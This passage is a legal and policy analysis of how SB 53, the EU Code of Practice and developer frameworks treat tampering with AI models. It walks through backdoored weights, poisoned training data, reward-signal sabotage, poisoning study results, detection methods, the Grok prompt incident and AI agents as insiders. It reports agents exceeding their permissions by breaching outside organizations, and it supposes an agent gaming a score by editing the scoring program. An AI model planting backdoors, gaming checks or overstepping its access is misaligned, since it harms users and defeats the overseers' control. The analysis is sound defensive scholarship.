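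The new version also introduces "Security Level 2+", which starts from the second of RAND's five levels and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who are not states. Google's examples include dedicated insider risk teams, background checks, sandboxes for untrusted inputs and "review of model training data for signs of tampering". The last nearly repeats the wording of the only measure against sabotage that the Code lists. Google seems to have taken the phrase "unauthorized modification" from SB 53 and the training data review from the Code, although its list of changes doesn't mention either. OpenAI's framework contains neither the phrase nor the training data review.

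Google is less clear about what it means by modification. Its stated reason for guarding against modification is that someone could remove a model's safeguards and gain access to its dangerous capabilities. This describes an attacker who retrains a model to stop refusing requests for help with a weapon. A backdoor or a secret loyalty is a different problem, because it can leave every safeguard in place and harm people who use the model as intended.

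Google's wording doesn't limit its promised protection to preventing the removal of safeguards, though it could be read that narrowly. Its glossary defines security mitigations as measures to prevent unauthorized modification or exfiltration "by unauthorized actors", without mentioning safeguards. An engineer with permission to edit checkpoints isn't obviously an unauthorized actor, but Google wrote Security Level 2+ partly to deal with insiders. The data review also suggests a wider concern, since it can catch tampering unrelated to safeguards.

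Google counts checkpoints as part of the model, so protection for its weights can begin well before the model is finished. It says it applies security measures throughout the lifecycle, including during training. Its Secure AI Framework, a general approach to security, covers every layer of its AI systems "from data and infrastructure to models and applications". That description would naturally include training code, but it isn't a control that an outsider could test.

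### How firmly Google commits itself

Google recommends Security Level 2+ for models that reach certain dangerous levels of ability to help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyberattacks, or manipulate people on a large scale. A model early in its training has none of these abilities. Google says it applies mitigations before a model reaches such a level "where appropriate", so it can decide when data reviews begin. Like the phased defences in the EU Code, this approach makes more sense against theft than against poisoning.

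The framework also allows Google to accept a lower level of security if it considers that level adequate, for example because it matches the security of other companies' comparable models. If no rival reviewed its training data, Google could arguably skip that review too. Google may also lower the recommended level for a model that is no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. This rule, like the Code's exemption for models weaker than a downloadable one, makes sense for theft but not for tampering.

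Google introduces its examples of Security Level 2+ measures with "may include", so it could leave out the data review without clearly breaking the framework. It also says it follows the goals and principles behind RAND's levels but not the specific measures in RAND's report. The Attorney General would therefore find it hard to prove a violation unless Google had done very little to protect against insiders.

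Controls against a single powerful insider, described as measures "to prevent unilateral access," appear only at Security Level 3. Google recommends that level for models that have already accelerated AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate. It recommends Level 4, which adds measures to isolate the weights, once a model can do the work of any of its own teams working on AI capabilities. Google concedes in a footnote that RAND's levels were not specifically designed for models that speed up AI research, but says they are the most useful reference available.

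One passage seems to contradict the new emphasis on insiders. Google writes that its baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, deal effectively with "insider misuse", and that it needs no additional mitigations at this stage. Since the passage appears in the part on deployment, it probably concerns employees who use a dangerous model to cause harm, rather than employees who alter a model. But background checks and access restrictions are also the first defences against tampering, so Google's confidence in them may well extend to tampering too.

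The GovAI commentary calls version 3.1 a meaningful improvement, and singles out the higher security standard. Its main criticisms are that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability, and that its governance section doesn't specify who makes which decisions. Both criticisms matter for tampering, because an outsider would want to know who can approve a change to a training run and who would find out if that person abused that power.

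### METR's template

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has published a template for developers called *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The version dated 18 November 2025 is written from the perspective of a hypothetical developer and draws mainly on the EU Code, but also on SB 53 and METR's own survey of company policies. An August version drew on the Code and the survey but not on SB 53, which was not yet law.

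METR warns that the template may not fully comply with either text, and says it doesn't consider the template state of the art or sufficient to reduce risks to acceptable levels. The Code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, so by METR's own assessment, a Signatory that copied the template unchanged would fall short. The template is therefore more useful for learning what the two texts require than for designing good security.

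METR's template is clearest about timing. Its hypothetical developer starts to identify, analyse and mitigate risks when pretraining begins, and continues through everything it later builds on that run. In support, METR cites the European Commission's guidelines, which treat the start of the large pretraining run as the start of a model's lifecycle. This is a good answer to the argument that the Code ignores early checkpoints. Google makes a weaker commitment, promising to act "where appropriate" before a model becomes dangerous.

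The template follows the Code closely on weights and copies that exemption. In the summary of the August version, METR (2025) lists encryption of unreleased weights, limits on unmonitored internal access to them and measures against insiders. The November summary shortens this to "robust security mitigations". Neither summary mentions alteration of weights or checks on training data for tampering, although the August one lists data filtering as a safety measure. The August version also sets a security goal of preventing theft for models that can carry out damaging cyberattacks.

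The emphasis on access and theft reflects the policies available to METR. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve companies' policies, defines model weight security as measures to prevent unauthorized actors from accessing weights. This definition covers an intruder who edits a checkpoint, but not an engineer who edits one they are authorized to open. The comparison uses version 3.0 of Google's policy and an older version of Anthropic's. These predate Google's switch to "unauthorized modification" and Anthropic's plan for central logs, neither of which METR's summaries mention.

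METR also interprets the Code as requiring a framework to describe how the company will meet the Code's commitments, including the one on security. On that interpretation, a Signatory's framework should explain what the company does about sabotage of training. Google's description of its data review partly does this. Anthropic's roadmap discusses the problem more fully, but Anthropic wrote a different document for regulators.

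In the table below, "not mentioned" refers only to the company document or METR summary named at the top of the column. A developer may use controls that it doesn't describe, and SB 53 allows it to redact some of the controls it does describe.

| | Anthropic's compliance framework (Anthropic's public summaries) | Anthropic's voluntary policy and roadmap | Google's framework, version 3.1 | METR's template (August and November 2025 summaries) |
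|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is alteration named? | Not mentioned; "protect model weights" could include it | Yes | Yes, as "unauthorized modification" | Not mentioned |
| Are training inputs covered? | Not mentioned, unless "AI sabotage" includes them | Yes, as a goal | Data, as an example; code and rewards not mentioned | Data filtering for safety (August); tampering not mentioned |
| Are insiders covered? | AI systems, through "AI sabotage"; people not mentioned | Yes, both people and AI systems | Yes, at Security Level 2+ | Yes (August) |
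| Is any control specified? | Not mentioned | Central logs (a goal); a check on which weights produce outputs (a prototype) | Data review and insider risk teams, as examples | Encryption and limits on internal access (August) |

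## Three tampering cases tested against both texts

Three hypothetical cases show how the two texts treat different routes to the same harm. In each, the backdoored coding model goes into service and writes code with a security hole whenever a request contains a certain phrase. In the first case, someone replaces the finished weights file. In the second, an engineer with valid access changes the training code or the reward signal. In the third, someone plants poisoned documents in the training data.

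### Hypothetical case 1: a replaced weights file

The developer has finished training and approved a checkpoint. The night before launch, someone copies the file, trains the backdoor into the copy elsewhere, and puts the altered version back under the original name.

SB 53's clause fits this case well. The stored weights differ from the ones the developer approved, and nobody with authority agreed to the change. The clause covers "internal or external parties", so it applies whether an employee or an intruder made the change. Taking the copy away was probably an unauthorized "transfer" as well.

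The best argument against coverage is that the culprit replaced the approved file rather than modifying it. A court would probably reject this, because otherwise a saboteur could escape the clause by overwriting every weight instead of a few. The case against coverage is stronger if the swap happens after launch, on the machines that serve customers, because coverage then depends on the disputed meaning of "unreleased".

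Whether the EU Code covers the swap depends on who made it. An intruder has gained "unauthorised access", which is named in Commitment 6. An employee whose job includes writing to that storage has not, so the case for coverage has to rely on Appendix 4.4's objective of reducing "sabotage to model training and use". The word "use" fits, since customers will be using the sabotaged file. A Signatory could reply that the only measure listed under that objective is a check on training data, which does not apply to a finished file.

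Other measures in Appendix 4 would make the swap harder, such as limiting how many people have direct access to the weights. But the European Commission's text doesn't mention the easiest way to detect a swap, which is to compare the file with a record of what the developer approved.

### How a hash reveals a swap

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice different files give different hashes. Nobody knows a feasible way to build a second file that matches a given hash.

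A two-terabyte checkpoint that uses two bytes for each weight holds a trillion weights. If someone changes one of them from 2.4 to 3.2, at most 16 of the file's 16 trillion bits change. The file stays the same size, and the model will almost certainly score the same on every test. But about half of the 256 bits in the file's hash will change, so anyone who compares the new hash with the old one will see the difference.

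A developer can use this as follows:

1. When it approves a checkpoint, it computes the hash.
2. It stores the hash where the people who can write to the checkpoint can't change it.
3. Each machine that loads the weights computes the hash again and refuses to start if the two differ.

At two gigabytes per second, one machine needs about 17 minutes to read the whole file, and several machines can share the work.

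The second step is the weak one because an attacker who can replace both the file and the recorded hash will pass the check. A digital signature makes this harder. The person who approves the checkpoint signs its hash with a secret key, and every machine uses the matching public key to verify the signature. The attacker then has to obtain the secret key, trick its holder into signing the wrong file, or disable the check on the machines. The Code's measure on confidential computing could help prevent the last of these because it calls for "attested" hardware, which can prove which program it has loaded.

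Hashes are also useful during a training run, before there is an approved final version. The developer can hash each checkpoint when saving it and check the hash before resuming from that file. The check would reveal if the file had been swapped in between.

However, a hash can't reveal a backdoor that was in the weights before the hash was computed. Suppose the training data was poisoned from the start. When the run finishes, the developer hashes and signs the two-terabyte file, and every machine confirms that all trillion weights match. The check passes even though the file contains a backdoor, because a matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since approval.

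### Hypothetical case 2: an engineer changes the reward

An engineer on the post-training team maintains the program that scores the model's answers, and adds a rule that gives a slightly higher score to code with a particular security hole when the request contains the phrase. The next scheduled run uses the new rule, so the developer's own training program writes the backdoor into the weights.

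SB 53 covers this case only if a change made through corrupted training counts as an "unauthorized modification" of the weights. The developer's best argument that it doesn't is still that an approved program computed the new weights in an approved run. The developer could also argue that the edit itself was authorized because the engineer had valid access. That argument is weaker, since permission to maintain a program hardly extends to sabotaging it, but it raises the separate question of who can authorize a change.

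The Code's phrase "sabotage to model training" describes this case almost exactly, but the measure listed with it would find nothing, because the engineer didn't touch the training data.

Appendix 4.3 also requires either a security team's review of "any software interfaces with access to model parameters" or automated reviews of the interface code. The training program reads and writes the parameters, so it is arguably such an interface. But the team's review is meant to find "vulnerabilities or data leakage", and a rule that rewards bad code is neither. The scoring program may not qualify as an interface, since it can send a number to the training program without accessing the weights. A Signatory could therefore carry out every measure in the appendix and miss this edit.

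Research on small models suggests that tampering inside the training process can work. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) describes an attack on a one-billion-parameter model whose layers were split between machines during training. The attack gradually added a backdoor to the weights. It succeeded up to 94 percent of the time, and still worked on more than 60 percent of unsafe prompts after further safety training. When the researchers added the whole backdoor at the beginning, the safety training erased it. The gradual version is also harder to notice because the weights don't change suddenly. However, decentralised training differs substantially from a run inside one company's data centre, so the figures may not carry over.

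*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies tampering closer to the engineer's. Many developers use a reward model, a second neural network that learns to score answers by training on pairs in which someone has marked the better one. The researchers swapped the better and worse answers whenever the prompt contained a trigger. Elsewhere, they poisoned 2 percent of the examples that teach a model to refuse requests, and the resulting backdoor worked on more than 90 percent of prompts with the trigger. A later round of training on clean preferences deactivated it. Clean training can therefore undo earlier tampering, but relying on this would be unwise because other backdoors have survived.

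### Approvals, logs and records of origin

Two-person approval is the obvious control against a lone engineer, but it works only if the training machines enforce it. When the engineer proposes a change, the system shows the changed lines to a second person who understands the code, and that person reads and approves them. The system then records the hash of the approved version, and the training machines run only that version. Otherwise, the engineer could get approval for a harmless edit and make a harmful one afterwards. The same procedure can cover the step size, the list of datasets and other settings.

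Approval fails as a safeguard when the reviewer is careless or complicit. It can also fail when the change is subtle, because a scoring program may contain thousands of rules and a reviewer on a deadline may not ask why one of them exists.

A tamper-evident log makes it hard to hide an event after it has been recorded. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone rewrites entry 40 in a log of 1,000 entries, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41, so the culprit has to rewrite the remaining 960 entries too. The developer can detect even that by regularly sending the latest hash to a separate system that the culprit can't reach. The log doesn't prevent a bad change, and it misses any event that the machines don't record.

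The third control is provenance, a record of where each checkpoint came from. Whenever the training system saves a checkpoint, it writes a signed record containing the hashes of the new checkpoint, the previous checkpoint, the training data, the code and the settings, along with the names of those who approved them. An investigator can follow these records back from the finished model to the first step.

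In the toy model, this is enough to distinguish the three identical files in which the weight is 3.2 instead of 2.4.

| What the tamperer did | What the investigator finds |
|---|---|
| Changed the recorded answer from 6 to 10 | The hash of the data differs from that of the approved data |
| Changed the step size from 0.05 to 0.15 | The hash of the settings differs from that of the approved settings |
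| Typed 3.2 into the saved checkpoint | Data, code and settings all match, but the file's hash differs from the recorded one, and repeating the step gives 2.4 |

Repeating a step is less conclusive for a real model. Large clusters add numbers in slightly different orders from one run to the next, so the results may not match to the last digit even if nobody tampered with the original. An investigator would have to decide how large a difference is suspicious. Repeating a whole run would also cost about as much as the original, though repeating short stretches between checkpoints may be enough.

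Neither text specifically requires these controls. Under Measure 7.1 of the Code, a Signatory's Model Report must include a high-level description of the training method and data. Measure 10.1 requires Signatories to track key decisions in their risk management. A company could satisfy both measures without being able to show which data and code produced a particular checkpoint. SB 53 leaves the choice of controls to the developer.

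### Hypothetical case 3: poisoned documents

This case has two versions. In one, an outsider publishes poisoned web pages, and the developer's software collects them. In the other, an employee adds the same pages to the stored dataset after the filters have run.

Under SB 53, the employee's version raises the same dispute as the altered reward case. The outsider's version fits the statute's wording much less well, because the outsider changed nothing that belonged to the developer.

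The Code covers the employee's version more clearly than any other tampering with training, because "checking training data for indications of tampering" is a listed measure. It is doubtful that it covers the outsider's version, partly because Appendix 4.4 is about insiders. The example in Measure 3.1 also refers to "data poisoning or tampering", as though these were two things, while Appendix 4.4 mentions only tampering. A Signatory could argue that publishing a new page isn't tampering with an existing dataset, so the mandatory check is limited to changes made after collection. But drafters often join overlapping words with "or", and most people would say that a dataset full of planted documents had been tampered with. The AI Office could also cite the Code's instruction to interpret its measures according to their purpose.

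The two kinds of tampering also need different controls. If the developer hashes its dataset when it finishes filtering, it can detect anything an employee adds later. Hashing can't detect poisoned web pages, because they enter the dataset before the first hash. To find those, the developer has to judge the documents themselves or their sources, and Banerjee and Aarne call this kind of auditing "significantly underdeveloped".

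They also point out that an attacker could hide a signal in data that look harmless. A compromised model could also pass a secret loyalty to its successor by writing synthetic text that the successor is trained on. A record of origin would then show that the data came from the developer's own approved model, which is what an investigator would want to see.

### How much poison an attacker needs

The much-quoted figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, normally on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data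 at random. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of data, and ran each setup three times, for 72 models in total.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough for any model. The 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which made almost no difference to the attack.

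The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

This is strong evidence about simple backdoors, but it doesn't show that 250 documents could produce the hypothetical coding model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training. In a smaller experiment, further clean training gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. In its account of the study, Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. It also thinks attackers find it harder to get their pages into a training set than to write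 enough of them.

The strongest follow-up so far, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a backdoor survives further training and whether it can cause a more dangerous behaviour. The team trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from an address the attacker controls. One trigger was a type of file path that could occur in a user's ordinary request. The other was a rare string of symbols that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it.

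| Model size | Success after all training, ordinary file path | Success after all training, rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These results are for the more effective of two ways of writing the poison. They also make the attack look somewhat more effective than it is, because Hu and colleagues tried each prompt 32 times and counted a success if any attempt produced the command. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a chance of about 8 percent would produce the 92.7 percent rate. The researchers defend this measure by arguing that a real agent would encounter the trigger many times. That is reasonable, since one success could compromise a machine.

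The clean training hardly weakened the file-path backdoor. In the largest model, its success rate was 92.0 percent after the first stage of post-training and 92.7 percent after the last. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, preference training deactivated a backdoor. The two studies used different triggers, behaviours and stages, so it is hard to say which difference explains the contrasting results.

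The attack required far more poisoned documents than the gibberish experiment, which used 250. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, the dataset contained about 500,000, or 2,000 times as many. With 2,500, the largest model ran the command on 1.4 percent of prompts, but that figure is very uncertain because it comes from a single run with the weaker trigger, and a model trained on 20 times as much poison ran it slightly less often. The 250-document result therefore doesn't show how many documents a dangerous, lasting backdoor would require.

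An attacker may still be able to poison half a million documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the text in Wikipedia, enough to poison about 0.27 percent of one common pretraining dataset. Poisoning that many documents would be even easier for an employee who can write to the stored data.

A larger attack also leaves more poison for the developer to find. Someone who read 5,000 random passages of equal length from the dataset used by Hu and colleagues would almost certainly come across some of it. In the largest dataset used by Souly and colleagues, with 250 poisoned documents, the chance would be under 1 percent. But the reader would also have to recognize the poison, and Hu and colleagues designed theirs to resemble ordinary documents.

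### Finding the backdoor in a finished model

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent on general tests after pretraining, against 58.3 percent for a clean model. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the attacker's command in 0.0 percent of requests on one set of tasks and at most 0.06 percent on another. The Code requires "open-ended testing" for unexpected behaviour, but a tester who doesn't know the trigger could test for a long time without seeing any.

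In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to test how well an auditor could recover an unknown trigger. The hypothetical auditor has the weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model for comparison. Three methods that automatically search for suspicious inputs found general ways around the models' safeguards, but never found a planted trigger.

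A simpler method did much better. It tried about 24,000 candidate triggers one at a time and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor was effective. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, so the result shows that an auditor would recognize a trigger after trying it, but doesn't show how the auditor would think of trying it. A list of 24,000 tokens gives 576 million ordered pairs, and a trigger can be much longer than two tokens. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, although a model whose safeguards are unusually easy to defeat deserves suspicion.

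Results from Microsoft are more encouraging. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft's scanner tries to make a model reproduce the poisoned examples it has memorized, then looks for repeated phrases that could be triggers. It flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones. But with only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of all clean models would still flag none of them about one time in eighteen. The scanner also works mainly on fixed triggers, and these figures are for backdoors with a fixed output. The hypothetical coding model would write a different security hole for each program, so it might well escape detection.

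An auditor may learn where to look for a backdoor's trigger without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method tested on a model whose backdoor responds to a marker for deployment. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, even though none of them set off the backdoor.

Because it is hard to prove that data or a model is clean, Hu and colleagues favour checking an agent's actions before it takes them. A developer could run the agent in a sandbox or require a person to confirm risky commands. These checks are a sensible defence against an agent that downloads a strange program, but they would do little about the coding model, which only writes code that looks normal. Hu and colleagues say they haven't shown that anyone can plant such subtle behaviour as durably.

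### What technical standards can add

Under SB 53, technical standards could play a role in all three cases. The first topic in a developer's framework is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The statute doesn't name any standards or require developers to adopt one. A company that disliked a standard's rules on training data could describe its approach to standards and leave those rules out of its framework.

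A company that does adopt a standard may take on more obligations than it intended. Suppose it promised in its framework, without qualification, to follow a guide such as SP 800-218A, NIST's publication on secure development practices for generative AI. Its duty to comply with the framework would then arguably extend to every practice in the guide that applies to it, including any on data and code that SB 53's own clause leaves unclear. The Attorney General would have a weaker case if the company wrote only that the guide had "informed" its approach, or if the guide made recommendations rather than set requirements.

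The NIST glossary's two definitions of integrity call for different controls. A hash and a signature are enough to show that nobody has altered a finished checkpoint since its creation. Showing that every change was specified and authorized also requires approvals and records of origin. A framework's commitment to protect the "integrity" of weights could therefore mean either a simple check on a file or control over the whole training run.

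The Code gives standards a similarly limited role. Signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" where these cover the Code's provisions. A standard that covered only weight theft would therefore not help a Signatory show that it had reduced the risk of sabotage.

Industry practice could matter more. The Code defines best practice as the approach that providers of these models accept as best at a given time. Under its recitals, appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, which goes beyond best practice. Google already cites reviews of training data as an example of its security measures, and OpenAI's older policy includes approval of changes to its systems. If most large developers began to sign their checkpoints and record where each one came from, a Signatory without such controls would find it harder to call its measures appropriate. It could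 still argue that the controls address a risk outside Commitment 6.

### The cases compared

No court or regulator has ruled on cases like these, so the entries below are interpretations of the two texts. In the SB 53 column, "covered" means that a large developer has to describe its practices against that kind of tampering and then follow them. In the Code column, it means that a Signatory has to take measures against it.

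| Hypothetical case | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder replaces a finished file before launch | Covered | Covered, as unauthorized access |
| 1. Employee with write access replaces it before launch | Covered | Arguable, as sabotage of use |
| 1. Intruder replaces the copy serving customers, while the weights remain private | Arguable, because of "unreleased" | Covered, as unauthorized access |
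| 2. Engineer alters training code or the reward signal | Arguable | Arguable; the objective fits but the listed check does not |
| 3. Employee adds poisoned documents to the stored dataset | Arguable | Covered, by the check on training data |
| 3. Outsider plants poisoned pages on the web | Probably not covered | Arguable, but weakly |

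## Who counts as an insider, and who can authorize a change

An engineer who secretly makes a training program reward insecure code has no permission to do so, whatever access the job gives. It is harder to say whether a change is unauthorized when an AI agent makes it during its assigned work, or when the chief executive orders it. SB 53's clause covers unauthorized modification by "internal or external parties", but the act doesn't define "parties" or say who can give permission. The Code of Practice is more specific about who counts as an insider, but it doesn't say who can give permission either.

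### The Grok incident

In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement on 15 May, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt. The change, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Someone had circumvented the company's review process for prompts. xAI had since reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

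xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that automated systems missed. The promise about employees implies that one of them was responsible, but as VentureBeat noted, xAI gave no names and no technical detail. Grok did blame "some rogue employee" in a reply to a user. That isn't evidence, because a chatbot has no special knowledge of who edited its prompt.

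xAI had given a similar explanation three months earlier, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had pushed an unapproved change to the prompt. If both explanations are right, xAI's review process was a rule that staff could ignore, and nothing in the software enforced it.

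xAI set up a public collection of prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) recorded no such disclosure by OpenAI or Google DeepMind for their frontier systems, so xAI went further than its main rivals. But a published prompt is useful as a check only if it matches the one in use. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI blamed a faulty system prompt. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that some of the wording xAI blamed was missing from its published history, and he called the company's manual process for publishing prompts inadequate.

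The July incident also shows the limits of controls on unauthorized changes, since an authorized change can still do harm. xAI traced the incident to an update to the code that feeds the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), and did not blame a rogue employee.

### A prompt is not a weight

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Editing it changes the model's input but does not change the weights. In the toy model, where the output is the weight times the input, raising the input from 2 to 3 raises the output from 4 to 6 while the weight stays at 2.

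SB 53's clause would therefore not apply if the Grok incident happened today. The incident-reporting duty wouldn't apply either, because nobody died or was injured and the model didn't deceive its developer.

A company's own framework could bring some prompt changes under SB 53. xAI (2025) lists system prompts among its safeguards because they tell its models to refuse dangerous requests. If an employee secretly deleted those instructions and Grok began helping users with weapons, the Attorney General could argue that xAI had failed to comply with its framework, even though no weights had changed. xAI might answer that one employee's breach is not the company's. This would be more persuasive if the company had built a review process that employees couldn't easily bypass.

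The Code's objective of reducing "sabotage to model training and use" fits the incident better. The European Commission's glossary defines use broadly, as use by the Signatory or other actors. An employee who secretly makes a chatbot push a political message is arguably sabotaging its use.

It is unclear whether the Code covers the change to Grok's prompt. The glossary limits deliberate insider threats to "hostile operations", and an employee running a careless experiment may not have been hostile. Recital (b) confines the chapter to models as opposed to AI systems, and a prompt is part of the system around the model, although under the same recital Signatories are to take account of surrounding software where they can reasonably foresee its effect on risk. The biggest difficulty is that Commitment 6 concerns only systemic risks, and Grok's remarks were too clumsy to fool many people. A subtler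 prompt that influenced the opinions of millions of users might be covered, because it might create the risk that the Code calls harmful manipulation. The listed check on training data would miss both prompts.

Measure 7.1 of the Code requires a Signatory's Model Report to contain the system prompt, so the AI Office has a copy of the company's approved instructions to use for comparison. Measure 7.6 also requires the company to update the report before releasing a deliberate change that materially undermines its case for the model's safety, but the company can't report a change it doesn't know about.

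### xAI's later frameworks

xAI's first framework under SB 53 is dated 30 December 2025, two days before the act took effect. xAI (2026) replaced it with a version that borrows much of its structure from the Code.

| | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers named | "A motivated non-state actor" | Non-state actors, insiders, state-sponsored actors and others |
| Stated purpose of controls on weights | Preventing theft and "unauthorized transfer" | Preventing "unauthorized transfer" |
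| Alteration of weights | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Internal use of models | Reviews risks such as evading oversight before extensive rollout | No specific review mentioned |
| Reports by employees | Anonymous reporting, with protection from retaliation | "Employee escalation"; no mention of retaliation |

xAI had publicly complained of an "unauthorized modification", so it is a little surprising that it didn't use the phrase about its weights. Both versions of its framework include role-based access controls, which would hinder someone trying to edit a checkpoint. But the framework mentions only transfer, so it arguably covers just half of SB 53's clause.

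The newer version does count insiders among the attackers that xAI's defences should withstand. It doesn't explain what those insiders might do, or whether they include AI agents.

### AI agents as insiders

AI agents now do a large share of the work at some AI developers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. In September Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. These are the company's own figures, and it used its own models to produce the September estimate. Some of this work presumably affects training.

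The Code counts hostile AI models and systems as insider threats, and Appendix 4.4 mentions sabotage "carried out by models". A model that planted a backdoor in its successor would count as an insider threat.

The word "hostile" is harder to apply to AI agents than to people. Suppose a developer tells an agent to raise a model's score on coding problems, and the agent edits the scoring program because that is the easiest way to do it. The agent may have no aim beyond a higher score, so it is unclear whether the edit is hostile. The definition includes accidents only when they leak a model, so read literally, it covers an agent that accidentally publishes a checkpoint but not one that accidentally ruins it. The Code's instruction to interpret its terms according to their purpose supports a wider reading. Under a narrower one, a company would have to work out an AI system's motives before it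 knew whether the duty applied.

An AI agent may not count as one of the "internal or external parties" in SB 53's clause on model weights. In legal writing, a party is normally a person or an organization, and the California Legislature used the word that way elsewhere in the act, for third parties who assess risks or receive access to a model. The drafters wrote "frontier model" when they meant a misbehaving model. For example, the tenth topic in a framework includes the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", and one kind of critical safety incident involves a model that deceives its developer. A court could therefore conclude that the clause on weights is about people and that other parts of the act deal with misbehaving models.

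On the other hand, SB 53 defines developers and affiliates as "persons" but uses the looser word "parties" in this clause. "Internal or external" suggests that the clause was meant to cover threats from any source. The law also refers to models "engaging in conduct", including conduct that would be a crime if a human committed it. The ten topics overlap elsewhere, so the mention of models in one doesn't exclude them from another.

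The narrower reading is probably the more natural one, and it leaves out only an agent that acts on its own initiative. If an outsider hijacks an agent and uses it to edit a checkpoint, or an employee directs an agent to do so, that person has modified the weights. The tenth topic covers some cases in which an agent acts on its own initiative. It doesn't clearly cover an agent that has permission to edit the scoring program and edits it badly, since such an agent may not have circumvented any oversight. If the agent also hid the edit from the developer's monitors, the developer might have to report it even without an injury, provided that the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

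Even if an agent counts as a party, the clause covers its change only if the change was unauthorized. An engineer's job and common sense limit what "improve the coding score" permits, while an agent's limits depend much more on its instructions and access settings. A company that gave an agent write access to the scoring program and told it to do whatever raised the score would struggle to call the resulting edit unauthorized. The edit would fail NIST's stricter definition of integrity, which requires changes to be both specified and authorized, because nobody specified it. SB 53 doesn't require changes to be specified. The clause therefore protects less as a developer gives its agents more freedom, unless the developer writes down what they may change.

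Agents have already gone well beyond what their developers intended. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, and METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured evaluations.

None of these incidents is publicly known to have involved altered weights, and the Grok incident involved only a prompt. They are evidence that agents can exceed their permissions, but not that agents have tampered with training. Even if the agents had altered models hosted by Hugging Face, SB 53's clause would not have covered models whose weights anyone could download.

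### When the chief executive gives the order

If the person in charge can approve any change, it is hard to see how that person could make an unauthorized one. A reply from Grok in May 2025 illustrates this legal problem. When a journalist asked whether the rogue employee was Musk, the chatbot replied, according to VentureBeat, that the boss "wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern". The reply is not evidence about the incident, and nothing public shows that Musk was involved.

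A company acts through its officers. If the chief executive has the power to approve a training run, their order is the company's permission, and an engineer who follows it is acting with authorization. SB 53's clause is about cybersecurity, which usually means protecting a company from people who act against it. A developer could also argue that a wider reading of the clause would let the Attorney General challenge any training decision by disputing whether the right executive had approved it.

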